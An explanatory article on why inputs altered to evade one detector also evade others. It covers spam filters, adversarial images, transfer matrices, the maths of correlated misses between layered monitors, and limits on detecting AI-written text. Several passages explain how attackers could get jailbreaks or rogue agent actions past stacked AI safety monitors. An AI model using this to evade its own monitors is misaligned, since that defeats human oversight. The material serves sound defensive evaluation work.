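# Why evasion of one detector carries over to detectors it was never tuned against

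## Detectors, evasion and what carrying over means

A detector gives an input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Examples include spam filters, antivirus programs, services that try to recognise AI-written text, and filters that block harmful requests to chatbots. Evasion means changing an input so that a detector misses it but it still serves its purpose, as when altered spam still advertises or an altered malicious program still runs. An input altered to evade one detector sometimes also evades another that was built by other people and that the evader never had access to. Researchers call this transfer. It matters most to organisations that run several detectors and rely on one to catch what another misses.

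### From score to verdict

Detectors compute their scores in different ways. A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the figures for the words in a new message. Monitors are detectors that watch an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes two kinds of monitor. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and scores each fragment of text as the model processes it. The other is a language model that reads the text and rates its harmfulness as a whole number from 0 to 100. With either design, the researchers cut a session into chunks, compare each chunk's score with a reference level, and use the largest excess as the session's score. They then set the threshold on harmless sessions to keep false alarms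 within a chosen limit.

A detector can be wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The miss rate is the share of bad inputs that it fails to flag. For AI-text detectors, Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two as the share of human writing that a detector labels as AI and the share of AI writing that it labels as human. With a score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$:

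$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless inputs with } s \ge \tau}{\text{all harmless inputs}}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{bad inputs with } s < \tau}{\text{all bad inputs}}$$

Suppose a spam filter gives each of 1,000 emails a score between 0 and 1, and 100 of the emails are spam. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Spam caught | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
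|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 90 of 900 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 18 of 900 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 75 | 25 | 3 of 900 | 25% | 0.3% |

The rows use the same filter and the same scores, and differ only in the threshold. Raising the threshold blocks less legitimate mail but lets more spam through, so no setting improves both columns at once.

Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, the programmer Paul Graham thought false positives in email filtering were so much worse than misses that they should be treated as a different kind of error. Other users can tolerate more false positives. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports on a single detector of malicious software packages running at two settings. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, its developers chose a false-positive rate of 0.1%,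 which produced about 2.5 real finds and 2.2 false alarms a day. For a company's security team, they chose 10%, a setting at which the detector had caught 90% of malicious packages in testing. The company used so few packages that the team saw only 1.24 false alarms a day, even though the false-positive rate was a hundred times higher.

The share of a detector's alerts that are false also depends on how rare the bad inputs are. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for AI agents that go rogue. A judge (a general language model asked for a verdict) caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since only 8.1% of the cases were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were real. A simpler pattern-matching monitor caught 86% of the rogue cases but wrongly flagged 78% of the others, so about 91% of its alerts were false.

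Published rates also depend on how people calculate them. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked the reported figures for a set of text-similarity guardrails and found that the public code had estimated rates by interpolating between thresholds instead of applying the threshold and counting. One classifier's reported false-positive rate was 50%, but direct counting gave 1.5% (23 of 1,500 harmless items). Default settings also complicate comparisons. When Epoch AI tested three AI-text detectors on their default verdicts, one flagged 19 of 495 human passages and the other two flagged none, according to The Decoder. When false-alarm rates differ like this, a gap between detectors' miss rates may reflect their thresholds as much as their ability to tell AI text from human text.

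### What counts as transfer

An ordinary error happens without anyone trying to cause it. For example, a short, politely worded spam message scores 0.47, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through.

Evasion requires intent. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) defines adversarial examples, the research term for evasive inputs, as inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err, and stresses that the attacker may fail. Otherwise the error rate on them would be 100% by definition and there would be nothing to measure. Evaders usually tune the change they make to an input, meaning that they use a detector's internals, scores or verdicts to choose it. If they tune the change to one detector and that detector misses the altered input, the tuning explains the miss. The same is true if they tune it to five detectors at once and it gets past all five. That may be a serious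 practical problem, but it isn't evidence of transfer.

Transfer is the success of an evasion against a held-out detector, one that played no part in producing it. In a 2016 experiment, which Goodfellow reproduces, Liu and colleagues altered images to fool four of five image-recognition networks, then showed the images to the fifth. They repeated this with each network in turn left out. The four targeted networks got every image wrong. The network left out got between 0% and 6% right, and only this figure measures transfer.

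"Held-out" is a stricter condition than much of the literature applies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes two kinds of transfer attack. In the first, the attacker trains a stand-in model on the target's responses, while in the second, the attacker never queries the target. Success with the first kind is weaker evidence that unrelated detectors share blind spots, because the attacker used the target's responses to produce the evasion.

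There's also the matter of what the held-out detector would have missed anyway. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, define transfer as a count of changed verdicts:

$$\Omega_X(f, f') = \left|\{x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x+\delta_x)\}\right|$$

Here $X$ is a set of inputs, $\delta_x$ is the change to input $x$ that fools model $f$, and $f'$ is some other model. In the example of the 100 spam messages, say filter B misses 8 of them at first. An evader then alters all 100 using only filter A, after which A misses 80 and B misses 35. If B's 8 old misses are among the 35, the change caused the other 27, and the formula counts only those. Many experiments, including those of Papernot and his co-authors, report the equivalent of 35. The gap is small when the held-out detector is accurate and large when it is poor. B's threshold matters too, since a lower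 one would catch some of the 35 but would also flag more legitimate mail. A transfer rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace the study of evasion back to 1988, with the first demonstrations on spam filters in 2004. That year, at a spam conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming presented an attack on POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter. Adding random words to spam barely worked. Graham-Cumming (2006) later reported in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then trained a second Bayesian filter on feedback about which messages had arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had identified additions that got spam through. He judged the method impractical, and cutting off the feedback defeats it.

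The demonstration involved two filters, but it was only a precursor of transfer, because the second filter was the evader's tool for beating the first. All the feedback came from the target, so the evasion was tuned to one detector, and Graham-Cumming's account mentions no held-out filter. The same article reviews a comparison closer to a test of transfer, by Wittel and Wu, also from 2004, in which additions that got spam past one filter failed against another. Critics objected that the test emails carried minimal header information, which most such filters use heavily. Graham-Cumming also quotes Paul Graham's 2002 argument that spammers cannot guess which words look most innocent, because those words differ from one recipient to the next. If that is right, filters that learn from different people's mail should be hard to beat with one message.

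Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied a related question with images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misread it, and they wanted to know whether separately trained networks would misread the same altered images. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves, trained two networks of different design on one half, and trained a third, with the same design as the first, on the other. Then they altered test images to make the first network misread them. The figures are the share of images each network got wrong.

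| Images shown | Network they were tuned on | Different design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, with the smallest change found | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of similar size | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered, with the change enlarged | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of the enlarged size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The noise rows are the control, and they show that the damage depended on the direction of the change, not only on its size. But the effect on the network with separate training data was modest until the researchers enlarged the change, and they wrote that its effectiveness "decreases considerably" there. The small changes also don't settle whether shared data matters more than shared design. The first network misread only 6.25% of the images tuned to the second, while the second misread 26.2% of those tuned to the first. The evidence is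 clearer with enlarged changes, where the two networks that shared data misread nearly all of each other's images.

Those were all neural networks. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tested whether the effect would persist across different kinds of model, again with handwritten digits. They compared a neural network, logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), a support vector machine (which finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes), a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method. Of the images altered to fool logistic regression, 91.43% also fooled the support vector machine and 87.42% the decision tree. The neural network was fooled much less often, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the images had targeted. A majority vote of all five got up to 44.14% wrong, but the voters included the model under attack, so the vote was not fully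 a held-out detector.

So evasion can carry over between detectors that use different algorithms, though how often it does varies widely. All five models were trained on the same 50,000 images, however, so shared training data could explain the carry-over. Digit images also give an evader unusual freedom, because slightly changing any pixel still leaves a valid image. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that changing one byte can crash a program or alter what it does. Carry-over rates from image experiments are therefore a poor guide to the rates for malware or text.

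### Why a miss might carry over

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can be at work in the same case.

- The evidence is gone from the input: the change removed whatever marked it as bad, so no detector that reads the altered version has anything to find.
- The detectors weigh the same cues, because models that learn the same task tend to end up with similar weights, which is the explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).
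- They learned the same fragile patterns, or non-robust features, which predict the label in the data but which a small change can reverse; *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that these belong to the data, so that separate models pick up similar ones.
- They inherited the same engine, labels or base model, and two products with different names are partly one detector.
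- The case is hard for everyone, and the detectors would have struggled with it whatever their design.

The remedy depends on why the evasion carries over. A detector from another supplier may help a great deal if the old ones share an engine. If the evasion has removed the evidence the old detectors relied on, a new one won't help unless it uses different evidence.

This matters for defense in depth, the practice of using several protections so that one can catch what another misses. The usual argument for it relies on multiplying miss rates. If two monitors each miss 10.5% of dangerous actions and their misses are unrelated, both should miss the same action only about 1.1% of the time. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, checked this on 560 actions that an AI agent might propose and that a monitor ought to block. Two language-model judges with those miss rates both missed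 29 of the actions, or 5.2%, nearly five times the prediction. When Yang paired one of those judges with a set of fixed text-matching rules, both missed 7, or 1.3%, about what multiplication predicts. The value of a second monitor thus depends heavily on error correlation, the extent to which two detectors miss the same inputs. Nobody in Yang's test was adapting actions to get past the monitors. An evasion that transfers would push the joint miss rate higher, and Yang cautions that even if a pair's errors look independent on such data, that is no assurance against an attacker who aims at the cases both miss.

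## How shared misses are measured

### Reading a transfer matrix

Researchers usually report transfer as a matrix. Each row is a detector the evader tuned against, each column is a detector that then scored the altered inputs, and each cell gives the miss rate. In an invented example with three detectors and one set of 100 bad inputs, an extra row at the bottom shows what each detector missed before anyone altered the inputs.

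| Tuned on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| B | 45% | 85% | 35% |
| C | 12% | 10% | 80% |
| Nothing (unaltered inputs) | 5% | 8% | 34% |

Only the cells off the diagonal can show transfer, because only they test a held-out detector. The bottom row gives each detector's misses on the original inputs, which are needed to tell transfer from a detector's ordinary weakness. Of the 100 inputs tuned on A, 40 got past B and 36 got past C. B originally missed only 8, so the alterations caused at least 32 of its 40 misses. C originally missed 34, so the alterations may have added only 2.

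A matrix need not be symmetric. *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017) compares four versions of a model that recognises handwritten digits, and gives each version's error rate on ordinary images (1.4% to 1.8%) beside the matrix. One version misread only about 3% of the images altered to fool two of the others, barely above its usual 1.8%. However, images altered to fool that version carried over to the other two.

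A stricter approach is to drop inputs that a detector already got wrong before any change. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) count a transfer only if both models classified the original image correctly. They began with 19,025 images that all seven of their models recognised, yet ordinary noise or a change of contrast made at least one model misclassify about half of them. A matrix therefore also needs a control row of changes not tuned against any detector, like the random noise in the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues. Transfer rates could also differ by as much as 12.5% depending on which 1,000 images Ozbulak's team drew.

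The way researchers count can change which detectors look vulnerable. According to *TREND* (2020), more altered images transfer to accurate models than to inaccurate ones, because an accurate model has more correct answers to lose. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) measured success rates and found that transfer was strongest on the task where their models were least accurate, telling men from women in photographs. They also found that when one class made up only 20% of a model's training images, altered images from that class got through easily, while those from the majority class rarely did. A single pooled figure would hide this difference, which is a reason to report misses on bad inputs separately, since malware and hate speech are often the rare class in training data.

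### The joint miss rate of two detectors

A matrix scores one detector at a time, whereas an organisation that runs two wants to know how many bad inputs get past both. If the detectors have miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same set of bad inputs, and $r$ is their error correlation, the joint miss rate is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The formula is exact and follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, the joint miss rate is the average product of the two detectors' scores, and subtracting $p_1p_2$ from it gives the scores' covariance. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no outcome are $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Rearranging gives the formula.

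Suppose one detector misses 10% of bad inputs and the other 5%. The product is 0.5%, and the square root comes to about 0.065. At $r = 0.3$ the joint miss rate is therefore 0.5% plus 0.3 × 6.5%, or about 2.5%. Out of 1,000 bad inputs:

| Error correlation | Both detectors miss | Missed by the better detector, caught by the other |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 (lowest possible) | 0 | 50 |
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 45 |
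| 0.1 | 12 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 12 |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 50 | 0 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 makes joint misses five times as common here as they would be if the detectors missed independently. The weaker detector still catches half of what the better one misses, but that is less than the 90% expected if their miss rates could simply be multiplied.

The table stops at 50 because two detectors can't both miss more inputs than the better one misses alone. There is a lower limit too. If one detector misses 60% of inputs and the other 70%, the misses add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the inputs must get past both. These limits are the Fréchet bounds:

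$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

A transfer matrix also puts bounds on the share of inputs that both detectors miss. In the invented matrix, A missed 90% of the inputs tuned against it and B missed 40% of the same inputs, so between 30% and 40% got past both. The bounds are much looser at low miss rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that with error rates of 10% and 5%, the maximum rate of shared error is ten times the rate expected if the errors were independent.

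The upper bound also explains why $r$ stopped at 0.69. A correlation of 1 requires identical misses, and a detector that misses 100 inputs can't have the same misses as one that misses 50. With $p_2$ as the smaller miss rate, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_2)}}$$

A correlation of 0.3 in this example is 44% of the possible maximum. Both Gorbett's team and Yang divide the correlation by its maximum when they compare pairs with different miss rates. For the six pairs of language-model judges in Yang's test, dividing raised the median from 0.34 to 0.70, largely because one judge had a much lower miss rate than the others.

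It's tempting to skip all this and report how often two detectors give the same verdict. That figure is high for any two accurate detectors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) therefore compares the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong with the share that chance would produce. In the running example, chance alone gives 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%. At $r = 0.3$ the figure rises only to 90%, although joint misses have grown fivefold. A related measure, Cohen's kappa, rescales the difference so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical results:

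$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Here it comes to 0.28, close to $r$ but not equal to it.

Real pairs can be far more correlated than this. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two classifiers that rate the severity of network activity. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the other looked up the most similar past cases. On 82,332 records, they erred 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would err on 3.8% of records, but both erred on 13.4%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.612. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers' shared features and training data. The 13.4% includes harmless traffic that the classifiers rated too severely, so it is not strictly a joint miss rate.

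A lower correlation does not guarantee fewer joint misses, because the $p_1p_2$ term can grow at the same time. Gorbett and his co-authors trained probes on language models to classify claims as true or false, then counted the false claims that two probes both accepted. With one type of probe, pairs from different model families had a lower average correlation than pairs from the same family (0.35 against 0.42). But they accepted about as many false claims together (8.9% against 8.4%), partly because they included some less accurate models.

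The formula covers only two detectors, and checking every pair isn't enough for a larger set. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of bad inputs and every pair is independent. Each pair jointly misses 1%. All three could jointly miss anywhere from none to 1% of the inputs, while multiplication predicts 0.1%. Finding the actual rate requires counting the inputs that all three miss.

Overlap has the opposite effect on false alarms if a single flag is enough to block an input. Two detectors with false-positive rates of 2% and 3% will together block anywhere from 3% of harmless inputs, if the second flags every one that the first does, to 5%, if they have no false alarms in common.

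### Three questions that studies confuse

A joint miss rate measures how often two detectors both miss the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, argue that researchers often confuse it with measures of two other things. One is whether evaders who attack each detector separately can reach the same harmful goals against each. The other is what gets through the assembled system.

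| Question | How to test it | Answer in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Evaders tune separate inputs on each detector | 55 of 100 goals |
| Shared inputs | Testers show both detectors the same inputs | 0 of 120 inputs |
| Assembled system | Evaders tune on the whole system at once | Unknown until someone tries |

An evader can beat two detectors on many of the same goals without finding any input that beats both. Suppose one detector flags unusual wording and another flags harmful meaning. An evader with 100 harmful goals attacks each detector separately and finds one working input for each of 60 goals, with 55 goals on both lists. The inputs that beat the wording detector have ordinary wording and an obvious meaning, while those that beat the meaning detector have unusual wording and a hidden meaning. When testers show all 120 inputs to both detectors, each catches all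 60 that the other missed.

The pair may be unsafe despite the zero, because nobody has yet looked for an input that passes both detectors. An evader who faces both might find one for 40 of the goals, or for none. If the detectors only read inputs, and the separate searches found everything, the maximum would be 55, since an input that passes both also passes each. But real searches are incomplete, and in many systems one layer changes what the next receives. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an assembled system directly, more got through than tests of its separate parts had suggested.

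A high joint miss rate also doesn't mean that evaders can achieve many different goals. If 30 of 100 collected inputs get past both detectors, the joint miss rate is 30%, but all 30 might serve the same three goals, and an evader with any other goal might fail.

Yang's figures for pairs of monitors concern shared inputs, as do those of McDonnell and colleagues. A study that attacks each detector separately measures shared goals, even if it describes the result as detectors failing on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed say an earlier version of their work made this mistake.

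### What distorts the figures

**Small samples.** Joint misses are rare when both detectors are good, so an estimate of $r$ can depend on a handful of inputs. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, a test on 200 bad inputs should produce one joint miss if the detectors are independent and about five if $r$ is 0.3. When Yang paired the text-matching rules with another of the judges, there were only two joint misses in 560 actions. Yang measured the association with an odds ratio, the factor by which a miss from one detector multiplies the odds of a miss from the other. Its 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so the data are consistent with a miss from one detector making a miss from the other less likely (a ratio below 1) or much more likely. Yang therefore concludes that the test detected no association between the rules and the judges, but does not claim that it established independence.

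Larger samples narrow the range slowly. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) ran simulations in which the 95% interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials. When they reanalysed published comparisons of image-recognition models, many of the reported differences were not statistically significant. If the attack involves chance, researchers also have to repeat it. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran one attack three times on the same chatbot with no detectors installed. The correlations between the successes of each pair of runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17.

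A detector that never fires or always fires leaves $r$ undefined, because the square root in the joint-miss formula is then zero. If the detector never fires, its miss rate is 100% and the joint miss rate equals the other detector's miss rate. If it always fires, the joint miss rate is zero, but it also flags every harmless input. Kappa can be misleading here because, as Klein and colleagues prove, it equals exactly 0 whenever one classifier makes no errors and the other makes some. That looks like independence, even though one classifier had no errors to compare.

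The problem is harder to spot if researchers count an evasion as successful only when the chatbot behind the detector gives a harmful answer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, two detectors that blocked none of 800 prompts had a correlation of exactly 1, because both passed every prompt to the same chatbot, which answered some harmfully and refused others. The transfer matrix was misleading for the same reason. Many of its off-diagonal figures were high, but the column for the chatbot with no detector contained similar figures. A detector that blocks almost everything will have a low correlation with most other detectors, because it leaves so few misses to compare.

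**Unreliable graders.** Someone or something has to decide whether each evasion worked, and that grader makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the effect on a measured success rate. If $\alpha$ is the true rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected result is

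$$\text{measured rate} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

They describe two systems that are equally safe, each with a true rate of 50%, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, say, the grader has $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the first system's answers but $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$ on the second's. Its overall accuracy is the same, but it makes more false negatives on the first system and more false positives on the second.

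Random grading errors tend to hide a real correlation between two detectors' results, while a grader that makes the same mistake about both can create a false one. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that an automated grader changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated calls with identical text. It also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader judged 167 of those harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most detectors.

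Some disagreements come from scoring rules rather than mistakes. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it counted as a miss, and switching between the two rules reversed five of the study's conclusions. The number of attempts allowed can also change the result. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison that gave one attack 392 attempts per request and the other attack only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

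Some inputs may also be wrongly labeled as harmful. Chouldechova's team examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that chatbots had answered 31% to 52% of the time when the prompts were unaltered. Some only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A detector that lets such a prompt through has made no error, but the baseline row of a transfer matrix would count it as a miss.

**Thresholds set on different data.** Setting every detector to the same false-positive rate makes their miss rates comparable only if that rate holds on the test data. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe's threshold to block 1% of a general collection of harmless instructions, but the same threshold blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. Such a detector may seem to share few misses with others only because it flags far more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

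Gorbett and colleagues show how much a threshold can change the measured rate of shared misses. When they used language models' yes-or-no verdicts at the default setting, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims. But the models tended to say yes. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that each model accepted as many claims overall as the probe it was compared with, the figure fell to 13.3%.

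## Changes that remove the evidence from AI-written text

An evasion can get past many detectors because the altered input now resembles a legitimate one. Most detectors of AI-written text work only from the words. If rewriting leaves a passage that a person could just as easily have written, no detector can recognise it from its wording. This is the most general cause of shared misses, because it doesn't require the detectors to have anything in common. But an evasion can also beat several detectors while plenty of evidence remains in the text, so shared misses alone don't show that the evidence is gone.

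### The limit that every detector shares

Suppose that passages differ in only one respect, their style, which is plain, mixed or vivid. The figures are invented.

| Style | Human text | AI text | AI text after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Vivid | 60% | 10% | 40% |

A detector that flags plain passages catches 60% of the AI text and wrongly flags 10% of the human text, a gap of 50 percentage points. After the rewriting it catches only 30%, and the gap shrinks to 20 points. No other rule produces a wider gap. The widest gap that any rule can produce is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text:

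$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_E \left|P_{\text{AI}}(E) - P_{\text{human}}(E)\right|$$

Here $E$ is any set of texts that a detector might flag. A distance of 0 means AI and human writing are statistically identical, and 1 means they never overlap. In the example, the rewriting cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.2.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this distance into a limit on detection. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For any detector,

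$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

The proof is short. At any threshold, the share of AI texts that a detector catches can exceed its false-positive rate $x$ by at most TV, and it can't exceed 100%. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate, so it can't be larger than

$$\int_0^1 \min(x + \mathrm{TV},\, 1)\,dx = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

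At TV = 0.5 the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, and at TV = 0.2 it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. By the same reasoning, the miss rate is at least 1 − TV minus the false-positive rate.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible miss rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 89% |

Combining detectors doesn't avoid the limit, because a rule such as "flag the text if either detector flags it" is itself a detector working from the same text. If two detectors together wrongly flag 2% of human writing and the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the pair misses at least 78% of AI texts, however differently the two work.

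Many detectors perform far below the bound, though, so lowering it doesn't necessarily make them worse. Sadasivan's team found that one detector improved after they rewrote the AI text, although it remained poor. The theorem implies that no detector can do well once the two kinds of text become similar enough, but not that every rewriting will hurt every detector.

The theorem holds for any two distributions of text, but the pessimistic conclusion people often draw from it also assumes that better language models produce text closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for this assumption. They trained small neural networks to imitate artificial three-word sequences, for which they could calculate the distance between the two distributions exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the original. They also estimated the distance between GPT-2's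 output and ordinary web text, and found that it was smaller for larger versions of the model. They concede that measuring the true distance for real text is extremely difficult. The distance also depends on whose writing counts as human, because a model might imitate one author well and the general population badly, or the reverse.

### What longer texts restore

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reject the conclusion that detection must become impossible. The distance in the formula belongs to whatever the detector judges at one time. A single post and a hundred posts from the same account have different distances, and the distance for the hundred is larger. If $n$ texts are independent and come from the same source, then

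$$\mathrm{TV}_n = 1 - e^{-nI + o(n)}, \qquad I = -\log \min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \sum_s P_{\text{AI}}(s)^{\alpha}\, P_{\text{human}}(s)^{1-\alpha}$$

The quantity $I$, called the Chernoff information, measures how easily a detector can tell the two sources apart, and $o(n)$ stands for terms that matter less as $n$ grows. In the invented example, the sum after rewriting has a minimum of about 0.963, so TV for $n$ texts is at least $1 - 0.963^n$. TV is 0.2 for one rewritten text, at least 0.31 for ten, at least 0.85 for fifty and at least 0.97 for a hundred. With a hundred texts, the best detector's false-positive and miss rates add up to less than 3%, even though each text alone is weak evidence.

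Chakraborty and colleagues also estimate how many texts a detector needs. For a distance of $\delta$ per text and a target AUROC of $\epsilon$, the number is, up to a constant factor,

$$n \sim \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

Halving the distance quadruples the amount of text required for detection, so an evader who can't remove all the evidence can still make detection much harder.

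The two results are compatible but suit different situations. The hopeful one assumes independent texts, a source that is entirely human or entirely AI, and a detector that knows both distributions well enough to tell which is likelier. A social media bot with hundreds of posts may come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a single essay doesn't, because its sentences share a subject and a plan, and a student may have written some of them. Chakraborty's team extend the proof to dependent sentences and find that the detector needs more text as the dependence gets stronger. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, argues that the impossibility result looks bleak partly because it leaves out the length and number of texts available.

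Experiments support the direction of the effect. When Chakraborty's team gave a simple word-based classifier two independent passages instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. In another test, rewriting lowered a detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer passages than on shorter ones, so the rewriting had weakened the evidence without removing it. The generators in these tests included GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all much weaker than current models, so the exact figures are a poor guide to text written today.

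### What the detectors read

Many AI-text detectors start from an observation about how language models write: they tend to choose words that a language model would find probable. Such a detector runs the passage through a model of its own. For each word, the model gives a probability $p_i$, based on the words before it, and a rank $r_i$, which is 1 if the word was the model's top guess. The simplest scores are averages over the $n$ words:

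$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log r_i$$

Other methods build on the same numbers. One divides the size of $L$ by $R$. Another, entropy, averages the model's uncertainty before each word. Fast-DetectGPT compares the passage's score with the scores of alternative versions. Lastde adds a measure of how much the probabilities vary along the passage, and Binoculars compares the passage's probabilities under two related language models.

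These look like separate methods, but a change to the text tends to move several of them together. Take an invented passage of four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, and ranks of 1, 1, 2 and 1. Suppose that the last word gives way to one with a probability of 1/16 and a rank of 8. With logarithms to base 2:

| Score | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −1.25 | −2 | Less like AI text |
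| Average log-rank | 0.25 | 1 | Less like AI text |
| Ratio of their sizes | 5 | 2 | Less like AI text |

An organisation that ran all three scores would gain little over running one, because a change tuned to evade any of them would probably evade the others too.

Trained detectors are classifiers that learn to separate texts labelled human from texts labelled AI. Some start from a general language model such as BERT or RoBERTa and learn their own cues, which are hard to inspect. Others use a list of measurements, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, grammatical errors and how well the text compresses. These cues are more varied than probability scores, but some overlap with them, since repetitive text is both easy to compress and easy for a language model to predict. Companies that sell detectors usually give customers a score without access to the model behind it, so a buyer may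 not know whether two products rely on the same cues.

### Lost evidence or a detector's quirk

If an altered passage evades three detectors, the alteration may have removed the evidence that AI wrote it. In that case the passage has become more like human text, and any fourth detector will struggle too. Or the alteration may have only disrupted a feature those three detectors happen to rely on, leaving evidence that a fourth could use.

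One way to test whether a change removed the evidence is to find or train a detector that still works on the altered text. If one works, the evidence is still there. Failing to find one is less conclusive, because a better detector may be possible.

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), the largest early comparison, found signs of both. It tested 12 detectors, four of them commercial, on more than six million texts from 11 language models. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts, though they couldn't get one detector's false-positive rate that low. They also altered the AI texts in 11 ways without consulting any detector, so the results measure shared weaknesses rather than transfer.

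Dugan and colleagues found that a setting that makes a language model less repetitive reduced accuracy for trained, probability-based and commercial detectors by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, each of the five most accurate detectors caught every text from its easiest combination of generator and settings. On their hardest combinations, they caught 0%, 0.1%, 6.7%, 14% and 40.3%. Four of those five hardest combinations used this setting. Human writing is also less repetitive, so the setting may well have removed some of the evidence that the text was AI-written. But Dugan and colleagues tested existing detectors and did not train new ones on such text, so they can't tell how much evidence remained.

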